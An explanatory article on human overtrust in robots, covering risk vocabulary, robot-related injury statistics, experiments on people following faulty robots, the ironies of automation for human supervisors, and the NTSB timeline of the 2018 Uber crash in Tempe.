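# Overconfidence in robots and the safeguards that keep robots from harming people

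## What does overconfidence in a robot mean, and why is it treated as a design hazard?

Overconfidence in a robot means trusting it to do more than it can. Factory welding arms, hospital delivery carts, stage humanoids and self-driving cars all move with enough force to hurt someone, so overestimating their abilities can result in a broken bone. Safety engineers therefore treat overconfidence as a hazard to design against, like a sharp edge or a hot surface.

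For decades the public had few chances to make this mistake. The first robot in a car plant began pulling parts from a die-casting machine in 1961, and the industrial robots that followed mostly worked inside cages, as Layne (2023) recounts in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*. Service robots such as vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers arrived early in this century, followed by "collaborative" arms that share a workspace with people. More than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have run in private homes, according to Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, and companies such as Tesla, Figure and 1X are developing robots for homes and workplaces. Many of the people who must now judge what a robot can do have not been trained to do so.

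### Users, robots and makers

Users can be overconfident in a robot, as some drivers are in automated cars. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018), in *Communications of the ACM*, describe videos of people sitting in the back seat while an automated system steers the car at highway speed. Tesla, whose "autopilot" they discuss, tells its drivers to stay attentive.

A robot's software can be overconfident in a purely statistical sense when it computes a chance of success, or a margin of safety, that is too high. Pagliarani and colleagues write the margin for contact force as 1 − F/F_max, where F is the force on the person and F_max is the most that the situation allows. Suppose the limit is 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a ten-kilogram bag. The software predicts a contact force of 60 newtons, computes a margin of 0.4, and moves the arm. But the person leans in, the force reaches 130 newtons,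 and the true margin is −0.3. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a positive predicted margin can mislead when perception, human motion or contact conditions are uncertain.

A maker can believe its product is safer than the evidence shows. The best-known case comes from outside robotics. The maker of the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine of the 1980s, relied on software instead of hardware interlocks, and the machine gave patients fatal overdoses.

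Distinguishing these is useful because a remedy for one may not fix the others. A louder warning might get the driver to return to the front seat, but it won't correct a robot arm's bad force estimate. An engineer can improve that estimate in the laboratory for years without learning that customers lean in.

### The vocabulary of risk and trust

Machinery safety has fairly settled definitions of hazard, harm and risk. A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as a moving robot arm. *Harm* is injury or damage to health, such as a broken wrist if the arm hits someone. *Risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

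*Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) collects definitions of *trust* from earlier work, the most common of which treat it as a person's positive expectation of someone or something else under uncertainty and vulnerability. Pagliarani and colleagues define *trustworthiness* as a property of the robot: the extent to which its body, behaviour and signals support appropriate reliance by both users and bystanders. People can place a good deal of trust in a friendly-looking robot before it has demonstrated anything.

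*Calibration* is the agreement between confidence and the actual rate of success. If a robot's software attaches a confidence of 90% to each of a hundred grasps and about ninety succeed, the software is well calibrated; if seventy succeed, it is overconfident. The same test works for people, at least in principle, and *overtrust* is the name for a person's failure of it on the high side. (Too little trust is also poor calibration, and can lead someone to switch off a robot that would have helped.)

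Automation bias and complacency are easy to confuse with overtrust. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion against better evidence, as when a driver sees that the lane ahead is closed but lets the car hold its course, assuming the car is right. *Complacency* is reduced watchfulness over a machine that usually works, as when a driver is reading a message and never sees the closure. Although drivers will often be both overtrusting and complacent, Aroyo and colleagues separate the two because an overtrusting person actively credits the system with more ability than it has, whereas a complacent one has stopped paying attention.

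### Overtrust in numbers

Wagner and colleagues define overtrust in a robot as a person misunderstanding the risk of an action because they underestimate the loss that would follow if the robot failed, the chance that it will fail, or both.

Suppose a woman uses a robot that helps her out of a chair. She expects it to bruise her once in 10,000 uses, but it actually breaks a bone once in 100. She has underestimated the frequency of injury by a factor of 100, and its severity as well.

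Her errors about frequency and severity multiply. If a bruise has a severity of 1 and a fracture a severity of 50, the harm she expects per use is 1/10,000, or 0.0001. The true figure is 50/100, or 0.5, which is 5,000 times as large. A leaflet that corrects only one of her beliefs leaves most of the error in place. If she learns that the robot fails once in 100 uses but still expects a bruise, her estimate rises to 0.01, which is 50 times too low. If she learns that the injury is a fracture but still thinks it happens once in 10,000 uses, her estimate is 0.005, which is 100 times too low. The weight of 50 is arbitrary, and safety engineers often sort injuries into classes instead of multiplying, but any weight well above 1 leads to the same conclusion.

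Her own experience will not correct her belief quickly either. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100 and each use is independent, the chance of getting through the first 50 uses unhurt is 0.99^50, or about 60%. Most users would therefore finish those 50 uses more convinced that the robot is safe. Over 200 uses, the chance of at least one fracture is about 87%, whereas her original belief implied about a 2% chance of even a bruise.

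She doesn't have to be reckless to do this, since using the robot is sensible given what she believes. Similarly, Wagner and colleagues wrote in 2018 that parents could reasonably send a child alone to a grandparent's house in a self-driving car if crashes were extremely rare, though they thought this assumption unlikely.

### Why the mistake counts as a design matter

ISO 12100, the international standard for assessing and reducing the risks of machinery, requires designers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Such misuse is use that the designer did not intend but that is easy to predict from ordinary human behaviour. The maker therefore cannot attribute an accident solely to the user without considering whether it was foreseeable that someone would ignore the manual or climb the fence.

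Overreliance on a robot is a design hazard whenever it is predictable. Aroyo and colleagues classify overtrust as a misuse of automation, meaning inappropriate use that stems from false beliefs about the system. Wagner and colleagues report that 95% of the participants in a staged fire emergency followed a guide robot or stood by it, which suggests that designers can anticipate overreliance. Factory accidents had suggested the same decades earlier.

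*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes two such accidents. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, jumped over a safety fence instead of unhooking it, which would have cut the robot's power. He accidentally activated the arm, and it crushed him. His colleagues did not know that opening the fence would turn the robot off. In 1984 an American die-cast operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor. He seems to have thought the robot's back end was safe, but it pinned him against a pole, described as a steel safety pole in *Robotics*, a page from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. He had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks before.

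The 1984 death is close to a pure case of overtrust, though we can only infer what the worker believed from where he stood. Urada's death is harder to classify because nobody knows why he went over the fence, and haste would explain it as well as misplaced confidence would. The difference may not matter much to a designer. In both plants, a worker with a small job to do took a shortcut into the robot's area, and designers could have foreseen the hazard of a machine that stays powered on when someone does that.

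Designers cannot anticipate every foolish act, and a rule that made them try would produce machines too restricted to be useful. The standard allows for this with the word "reasonably", but it doesn't define the limit. Overreliance on an autopilot still seems well within what designers can reasonably be expected to foresee. Wagner and colleagues observe that a system which steers by itself while its driver must remain vigilant puts that driver in a difficult psychological position, since minds wander. If a product's safety depends on behaviour that many people cannot keep up, the maker has a design problem, even if the manual tells customers to behave that way.

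The designer's duty does not relieve others of responsibility. After a supervisor at a GE Appliances factory in Alabama died in running machinery in July 2024, an OSHA investigation found that the company had allowed workers to bypass the machines' safety doors. Manufacturing Dive, a trade news site, reports a penalty of $193,585. The article does not specify whether the machines were robots, but an employer can let workers bypass a robot's guard in the same way.

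### What physical force changes

Software that only gives advice can do harm only when someone acts on that advice. If a program recommends the wrong dose of a drug, a nurse has a chance to notice before giving it. A robot can act on a wrong estimate directly, sometimes moving faster than anyone can step back, and it may hit a bystander who never decided to rely on it.

The severity of the blow depends on factors that are hard to see. Pagliarani and colleagues list speed, the effective mass behind the point of contact, a narrow or pointed shape, energy stored in springs, gravity, and aggressive feedback in the controller. Any of these can make even a soft-looking robot dangerous. Severity also depends on which part of the body the robot strikes and whether the person has room to recoil. A user who judges by appearance therefore has little information about how severe the harm could be, which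 is one of the two things people misjudge when they overtrust a robot.

Tests at the German Aerospace Center show how much a robot's tool and control mode can matter. Researchers drove a lightweight KUKA arm, which might easily have passed for harmless, into lamb tissue and artificial skin, in some trials with a screwdriver, knife or needle attached. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* reports that the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue when collision detection was switched off.

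A robot without a suitable sensor will also keep going after it injures someone. In January 1979, Robert Williams, aged 25, became the first person killed by a robot in the United States. A one-ton transfer vehicle struck him from behind as he fetched parts by hand from a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan. The machine kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour.

### How often robots injure people

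Robot-related deaths at work are rare in the United States. Layne, an analyst at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless" and confirmed 41 such deaths from 1992 to 2017, fewer than two a year. By comparison, the country recorded 5,070 fatal work injuries of all kinds in 2024.

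In 32 of the 41 deaths (78%), the robot made direct contact with the victim while moving under its own power. At least 24 deaths (59%) happened during maintenance. Where the task was recorded, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These jobs recur in any plant, so designers can expect people to come within the robot's reach to do them.

Layne thinks 41 deaths is probably an undercount, because the census had no separate code for robots and the search depended on the wording of short narratives. Each period of five or six years had seven to nine deaths, while worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 to about 400,000 a year. The risk per robot may have fallen, but the study has no figures on how many people in the United States worked near robots, or for how long.

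No later official count of the same kind is available. The closest source is the accident database of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In May 2025, OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" listed 20 entries from January 2019 to February 2024. Nine are marked as fatal, including one death from natural causes. In the most recent of the nine, from February 2024, a robot arm crushed a worker's chest. The list does not cover every accident, and a robot did not necessarily cause the harm in each entry. One of the fatal entries, for example, concerns a "wind-up machine".

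Nonfatal injuries are far more common. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. It attributes 66 injuries to stationary robots, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, and 27 to mobile robots, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

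*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of claims, 1,076 in total. About 85% involved medical care only or at most seven days off work, while six claims for permanent total disability made up about half of the $8.3 million total cost. Claims fell by 51% over the two decades, which the researchers tentatively link to better safety standards and better technology. The label "robot-related" is broad. A fifth of the claims were for overexertion and bodily reaction, a category that includes strains from lifting robot parts.

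None of these figures measures overconfidence. In 55% of the Ohio claims, the description had too little detail to tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in a third it was unclear whether the robot had power. What the worker believed about the robot is even harder to record. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* (2019) also reports that injury data systems lack detail on how robot incidents happened. The statistics therefore show that robots injure people and in what circumstances, but not what share of the injuries began with misplaced trust.

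### The humanoid incidents of 2026

Those records include few accidents involving humanoid robots. The public knows about such accidents mostly from short videos, several of which have been collected by Infobae, an Argentine news site. Infobae dates the kick in the table below to early 2026, followed soon afterwards by the California episode and later by the blow to the child. It gives no dates for the other three incidents.

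| Incident | Evidence | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| China: a Unitree G1 turns towards the front row during a dance, hits a child in the face and brushes another | Press account naming the model; no investigation cited | Not established |
| A Unitree robot kicks its operator in the groin at a demonstration | Press account, brief | Not established |
| California: staff remove a similar robot from a restaurant after erratic movements at a Disney event | Press account, brief | Not established |
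| Saratov, Russia: a robot kicks and swings at a shop customer who has pushed it, until two employees hold it | Video; one viewer called it "pure show" | Not established |
| A robot hanging from a hook flails its arms towards two technicians after a command | Security-camera video; place not given | Not established |
| A humanoid strikes several workers on its supposed first day at work | Viral video; model unknown, location uncertain, no official statement | Not established |

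Infobae blames technical faults in software or calibration for most documented cases, but it cites no investigation for any of the six, so that explanation is a guess. A robot that steps and swings its arms to regain its balance after a shove may also look as if it were fighting, and a video made for attention may be staged. The dance in China is the most relevant of the six to overconfidence because, whatever the cause, children were within reach of the arms of a 35-kilogram machine, and somebody had either judged that distance safe or not thought about it.

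The same article describes an older and much better documented case, though it involves a factory robot, not a humanoid. At Tesla's plant in Austin, Texas, a robot that moved aluminium parts caught a software engineer. According to the injury report filed with the authorities, someone had forgotten to switch off one of three robots on the line, another worker had to press the emergency stop, and the engineer suffered a cut to his left hand. Witnesses told The Information, a technology news outlet, that the robot pinned him and drove its metal claws into his back and arm.

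## Do people trust robots more than they should?

People trust robots too much in some situations, but experiments don't support the claim that they generally do. Accident reports seldom record what the injured person believed about the robot, but researchers can make a robot fail in front of someone and see whether that person still relies on it. In the best-known experiments of this kind, most people kept relying on the robot. In other studies, people turned a robot away at a door, dismissed its moral advice or lost faith in it after two mistakes.

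### Following a robot through a fire alarm

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with a staged fire. Each of the 26 participants first followed a guide robot to a meeting room on what seemed to be a routine errand, and half of them saw it navigate badly on the way. While they filled in a survey with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the corridor and set off the alarm.

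Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a hidden researcher drove a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot". In some runs, the robot entered the wrong room and circled twice. When participants came out after an alarm, the robot was lit with red LEDs and its white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs, was in another direction. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions. Paul Robinette, who ran the study for his doctorate, said the team had expected people to ignore a robot that had just got lost.

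The team then tested more obvious faults on fewer people. The institute reports 42 volunteers in total, most of them college students, which leaves 16 for all the follow-up conditions combined. In one condition, the robot broke down on the way to the meeting room, and a staff member apologised and gave directions instead. Some of these volunteers still followed the robot when the alarm went off, according to Wagner, Borenstein and Howard's column in *Communications of the ACM*. In another condition, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit during the emergency, and most people did not leave by the safe route they knew.

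That last result doesn't necessarily mean that everyone who avoided the known route walked into the dark room. Some may have stood next to the robot, waiting for it to do something. The column's 95% figure is ambiguous in the same way. According to the institute, participants questioned the robot once it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and only some of them still headed for the dark room.

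The main result also rests on only thirteen participants, all of whom saw the robot fail and then followed it anyway. If the true rate were 80%, all thirteen would still follow it about one time in 18. The experiment is good evidence that most people in this situation will follow a robot that has just made a mistake, but it is too small to establish that nearly everyone will.

### Odd requests from a faulty robot

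In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) tested people who, unlike those in a fire, had no reason to hurry. Their companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), describes the set-up. Forty people aged 19 to 60 came one at a time to a house, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, so the friend's robot received them. For some participants, the robot moved smoothly and did what they selected. For the others, it sometimes drove the wrong way and got a selection wrong.

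The robot then asked the participant to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and look up a recipe on the friend's laptop. Finally, it gave the participant the password to the friend's account.

People who met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but their compliance did not differ detectably from that of the other participants. Compliance depended more on the kind of request, especially on whether people could undo its effects. Aroyo and colleagues describe a later experiment in which a robot obtained sensitive personal information from participants and got them to gamble money.

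In a study this small, though, finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose that 18 of 20 people had complied with the working robot and only 12 of 20 with the faulty one. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, would give a p-value of about 0.065, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the researchers would have reported no significant difference. Seeing the robot fail could therefore reduce compliance a fair amount without showing up in this experiment. The better-supported finding is that most participants complied with a robot they had recognised as faulty.

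### A robot at a locked dormitory

Participants in both of those studies had agreed to take part in research, but the people in *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) learned only afterwards that they had been in an experiment. In March 2016 the researchers placed a small wheeled robot, controlled by a hidden operator, at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories, where it asked passers-by to let it through. Signs at the doors told residents not to let others in behind them, and less than a week before the study students had received an email about thieves who got in that way. In some trials the robot carried a box of cookies and the branding of a fictional delivery company, Robot Grub. The 72 trials involved 108 people.

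| What the robot asked | Lone people who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asks to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asks to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| "Delivery" robot asks to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Most people who were alone left the plain robot outside, but most let it in when it carried a box of cookies. Most people in groups also let it in, perhaps because the presence of others was reassuring. People were not significantly more likely to let the robot out than in, but there were too few trials to tell much about whether they were thinking about security.

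In 15 trials someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. This is the study's most alarming result but also one of its least certain, because some people may have raised the idea only in the interview afterwards, when a researcher asked what concerns they'd had. A worry recalled only when prompted may have had little effect on what they did at the door.

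Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, which is too broad a use of the word. One woman let the robot in only so that she could share the video on Snapchat. People also hold doors for other people. The paper cites a US government report from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The plain robot got in much less often than those agents did.

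### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured deference more precisely, with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its opinion. The participant, who had been reminded that errors could kill children, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

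When the robot introduced itself, it said it could make mistakes. It was in fact useless, because it disagreed with the participant in half the trials regardless of who was right.

When the robot disagreed with them, people reversed their identification 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% of the time online. In those trials, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online, where guessing at random would have given about 50%. Decisions to fire or hold back followed much the same pattern. Having the robot in the room rather than on a screen made no detectable difference.

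People deferred to the robot more readily when their first answer had been wrong, and less readily when switching meant reclassifying civilians as enemies rather than enemies as civilians. In the laboratory, those who kept their first answer had started out more confident (about 66 on a scale of 0 to 100) than those who switched (about 49). The task doesn't resemble any real military procedure, and we can't tell from these results how trained operators would behave.

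### The reasons people gave

After the evacuation experiment, most participants said they had followed the robot because it knew more than they did, or because nobody would or could program it to mislead people. One of the lunch guests likewise expected a robot to "always give me the right answer". Several evacuees cited the robot's sign, which lit up during the alarm and made the robot look official.

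The Georgia Tech researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure, which people trust more readily when time is short. In the talk *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024) also raises the influence of fight-or-flight instincts. But nobody was in a hurry at the friend's house, where 26 of the 40 participants gave explanations that the researchers classed as "autopilot mode", such as having thought a request odd but followed it anyway. A few participants mentioned Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which ordinary people gave what they believed were electric shocks because an experimenter told them to.

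Holbrook and colleagues tried to determine whether people deferred to the robot because they were obeying an authority or because they believed it knew better. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their answers more often, and online participants on average rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. This suggests that people believed the robot knew better, since their opinion of its competence shouldn't matter much if they were simply obeying. However, people gave the intelligence ratings after the task, and someone who has just deferred to a robot has a motive to rate it highly.

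People may also trust a robot for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), participants searched an outdoor area with a robot, then answered a set of test items after hearing its recommendation for each, without learning who was right. The paper's main finding is that people trusted a robot that had paid attention to them even when it was wrong.

### Trust in the robot or trust in the researchers

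Participants in a university study can reasonably assume that nobody will let them get hurt. Salem and Dautenhahn (2015) raise this objection to their own work in *Evaluating Trust and Safety in HRI*. People may also comply because the novelty absorbs them, or because they see the robot as an extension of the researcher who programmed it. Eight of the 40 lunch guests mentioned the experiment when explaining what they did, and more may have had it in mind, since nobody asked them about it directly. The doubt is hard to remove because an ethics board would be very unlikely to approve a test that put people in real danger.

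The objection applies most strongly to the lunch visit, since the participants had good reason to think the letters in the bin were props. It applies less to the evacuation, because the volunteers didn't know what the study was about and the smoke and alarm were realistic. Still, they had signed up for a study involving a robot, and finding it lit up and ready outside the door might have made some of them suspicious.

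The objection does not apply to the dormitory experiment, the only one of these studies in which people did not know they were taking part. Compliance was high when the robot seemed to have a job to do, so it can't be dismissed as a laboratory artefact. But the experiment also produced the clearest refusals, from people who met the plain robot alone, so it gives the least support to the idea that anyone will do what any robot asks.

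Georgia Tech Research Institute acknowledges that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had previously made mistakes. If people followed the robot only because they felt safe, they should have followed it at least as readily in a simulation, where the danger was even less real. Something about the live setting therefore seems to have increased compliance, perhaps stress, the robot's physical presence, or the knowledge that an experimenter was nearby. Physical presence made no difference in the drone experiment, which is weak evidence against that explanation, but the tasks differ too much to rule it out.

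### Whether it was a mistake to follow

*Between map and maze*, a review of work on AI in healthcare, points out that the word "overtrust" implies a right amount of trust. Judging whether someone has exceeded that amount requires independent evidence of how well the system performs, as *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* states. The experimenters had that evidence because they had arranged for the robot to fail, but their participants had much less evidence to judge it by.

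In the fire experiment, participants knew a way out, but it led through smoke, and the robot pointed away from it. A building might well give its guide robot a map of the exits, and the robot's confusion over a meeting room is only weak evidence that the map is wrong. People also tend to head for the entrance they know and ignore nearer exits, a habit that evacuation robots are supposed to correct. Following the robot to the back exit was therefore defensible, though following it towards a dark room was much less so.

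The drone experiment had only two possible answers, so when the participant and the robot disagreed, exactly one of them was right. If the participant is right with probability p and the robot, judging independently, is right with probability q, the odds that the robot is right when they disagree are q(1 − p) to p(1 − q), which favour the robot whenever q is greater than p. A participant who is right 72% of the time should therefore switch to the robot's answer if she believes the robot is right more than 72% of the time.

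She had little chance of noticing that the robot was guessing, because she never learned the correct answers. The random robot disagreed with her in six of 12 trials. A robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with her in 0.72 × 0.1 + 0.28 × 0.9 = 32% of trials, or about four of 12, but it would disagree in six or more by chance about one time in six.

So her choice made sense given her belief, but the belief was unfounded, since she had no evidence that the robot was reliable and it had said that it could be wrong. This fits the definition of overtrust as underestimating the chance of failure. Ignoring a failure one has seen is a different fault and needs a different remedy. A record of the robot's accuracy would have helped the drone participants, but the evacuees had already seen their robot perform badly, and it didn't change what they did.

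*The Development of Overtrust* defines overtrust in a way that can count ordinary behaviour as an error. Participants imagined going on holiday and leaving their cat with a feeding robot. They could call to check that the feeding had worked, but they would miss a jungle trip if they did. The robot failed after several successful feedings, and anyone who had skipped the check counted as overtrusting. Many careful owners might also skip the check after enough successes, and whether they would be wrong depends on how often the feeder fails.

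### Stated trust and actual reliance

Pooled results suggest that a robot's failures do affect how much people trust it. According to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues combined 69 studies with 7,769 participants and found that the robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust. Characteristics of the person mattered less. For instance, a general readiness to trust had a correlation of 0.22 with trust in the robot, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation between people.

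The two sets of findings are compatible because people can lose trust in a robot and still rely on it. The lunch guests rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy, as the meta-analysis would predict, but still mostly did what it asked. A questionnaire alone would have recorded an appropriate loss of trust without showing that guests threw the letters away. Attitudes were still related to behaviour at the dormitory, where people who expressed more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to help the robot, with a correlation of 0.38.

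People's behaviour around a robot matters more for safety than the trust they report. If a manufacturer surveys its customers and finds them suitably sceptical, it still hasn't shown that they will step back from the machine.

### People who trust a robot too little

Trusting robots too little can also harm people, usually because they go without help that would have worked. Salem and Dautenhahn give the example of a patient who doubts a robot's competence and so ignores its correct reminder to take medicine. Such harm rarely appears in accident records because the robot did nothing wrong.

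In several studies, trust fell quickly after a robot made errors. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that people doing construction-style tasks with a robot became less willing to give it more work after as few as two errors. Apologies made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in the robot's ability. Optimists accepted a single error as normal, while pessimists wanted to see the robot correct it. In experiments by Esterwood and Robert, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after three violations.

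Trust also depends on the stakes. *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* reports that older adults liked a robot with a warm manner, but trusted it significantly less after it made a mistake with medication. In a storyboard experiment described in *The impact of peoples personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, the size of a domestic robot's error correlated with the loss of trust.

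People who lose trust in a robot undertrust it only if their estimate of its ability drops below its real ability. If a robot hands out the wrong pills, its patients should trust it less. But people can easily underestimate a robot if they react to the number of errors it makes instead of its error rate. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of making at least two errors in its first 40 tasks. A user who abandons it at the second error and does the job by hand, succeeding 90% of the time, will then fail twice as often as the robot would have.

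Few of these studies compare people's trust with a known level of performance, so undertrust is harder to demonstrate than falling trust. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* makes that comparison, using image classifiers that were right 80% of the time. The researchers counted under-reliance whenever a participant stepped in although the machine could have labelled the image correctly. They measured over-reliance in the same sessions, and both errors fell when the machine was better at assessing itself. The experiment had eight people per round, so it is useful mainly as a model for larger ones.

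In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, some participants received advice on ethical dilemmas from a robot. Many questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong, and none described following its advice blindly. Those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. We can't call this undertrust without knowing how good the robot's moral advice was, but these participants were far less deferential than those in the drone experiment.

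### Conditions that favour each error

The contrast between the two military studies suggests that trust in a robot depends heavily on the kind of task. Identifying a briefly shown symbol seems like a job for a machine, and participants who were unsure what they had seen had an obvious reason to defer to the robot. On moral questions, people have their own convictions and doubt that a robot has any. In both studies, participants seem to have judged the robot by how well it suited the task. This is a sensible but limited guide, because a robot can seem well suited to a task and still do it badly.

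Feedback may matter as much. The drone participants never found out whether the robot had been right, while people in the construction study saw it fail and adjusted. People are therefore more likely to overtrust a robot when its mistakes stay hidden or surface late, and to undertrust it when each mistake is obvious and its successes go unnoticed. The evacuation study is the exception, because participants saw the robot fail and followed it anyway. Danger, haste and an official-looking sign may have outweighed what they had seen, or they may have thought that a robot that got lost on an errand could still know the way out.

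People do not always trust a robot less when it shows uncertainty. In *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), a field study of an urban robot that showed passers-by when it was uncertain, ten participants said this made them trust it more, and six said it made no real difference. Some saw the robot's search for information as part of its training, so they expected it to improve.

The same person can also rely on a robot too much until it fails and too little afterwards. In an evacuation, trusting a robot can be dangerous even when it works properly. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* warns that people may lose time by waiting for a robot to arrive before they start to leave.

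## Why is a human supervisor a weak safeguard?

People are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails. Makers of partly automated cars and other robots often count on a person to notice mistakes and take over, but that person pays less attention as the machine improves and loses skill from lack of practice. When a failure does happen, the person may have only a second or two to deal with a situation the machine couldn't handle.

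### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, when most robots still worked inside safety cages. She was a psychologist at University College London and wrote mainly about industrial plants run from a control room. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one expected. Designers automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, then leave those same operators to do the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate.

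Vigilance experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log was a classic way to hold their attention, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

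Later research found the same weakness in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reviews this work. People are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails, so they tend to be more complacent when supervising more reliable machines.

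Operators also lose skill when they stop practicing. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Someone who used to run the plant by hand but now only monitors it may be a novice again. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

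The supervisor also takes over without preparation. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor summoned by an alarm has to act on very little information. Something is probably wrong by then, so the job calls for more skill than usual. The automation may also have hidden the problem by compensating for it until it no longer could.

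Even an alert, well-practised supervisor has difficulty checking a machine's decisions. If a computer has the job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, the supervisor can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that failures which unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that if engineers can't provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. In much of city driving, failures unfold that quickly. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her idea to the standard remedies of human-factors engineering, including training and procedures, arguing that these can also enlarge the problem they are meant to solve.

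### Why a better robot may bring little extra safety

Suppose a robot makes one dangerous error per 100 hours and its supervisor catches 90% of them, so one gets through every 1,000 hours. Engineers then make the robot ten times as reliable, so that it errs once per 1,000 hours. In a working year of 2,000 hours, the supervisor now sees two errors instead of 20, grows less watchful, and catches only 40%. About one error then gets through every 1,670 hours, so making the robot ten times as reliable has made the people around it less than twice as safe.

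The rate of uncaught errors is e × (1 − c), where e is the robot's error rate and c is the share of errors the supervisor catches. A smaller improvement in the robot can leave people worse off. If the robot becomes only five times as reliable and the catch rate still falls to 40%, an error gets through about every 830 hours, which is more often than before. The supervisor would have to catch 50% of the errors to keep the rate of uncaught errors the same.

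These catch rates are invented, and a real supervisor's might fall by much less. But the formula treats all errors alike, and the ones left after years of engineering are probably the strange ones that a person would also find hard. Owners may also use a better robot more. If a company doubles its fleet because of the tenfold improvement, the total number of uncaught errors rises 20%.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

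On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving software was following a test route in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator in the driver's seat to monitor it. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) when a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her.

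The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's own data and from a camera that faced the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Laser scanner (lidar) detects an unknown object, assumed to be stationary | Looking down |
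| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object; predicted path switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, soon predicted to travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle fully in the car's path, too late to steer around; one-second delay on braking begins | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
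| 0.2 | Delay ends; alert sounds and gradual slowing is planned | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Operator's steering switches the software off | Turns the wheel |

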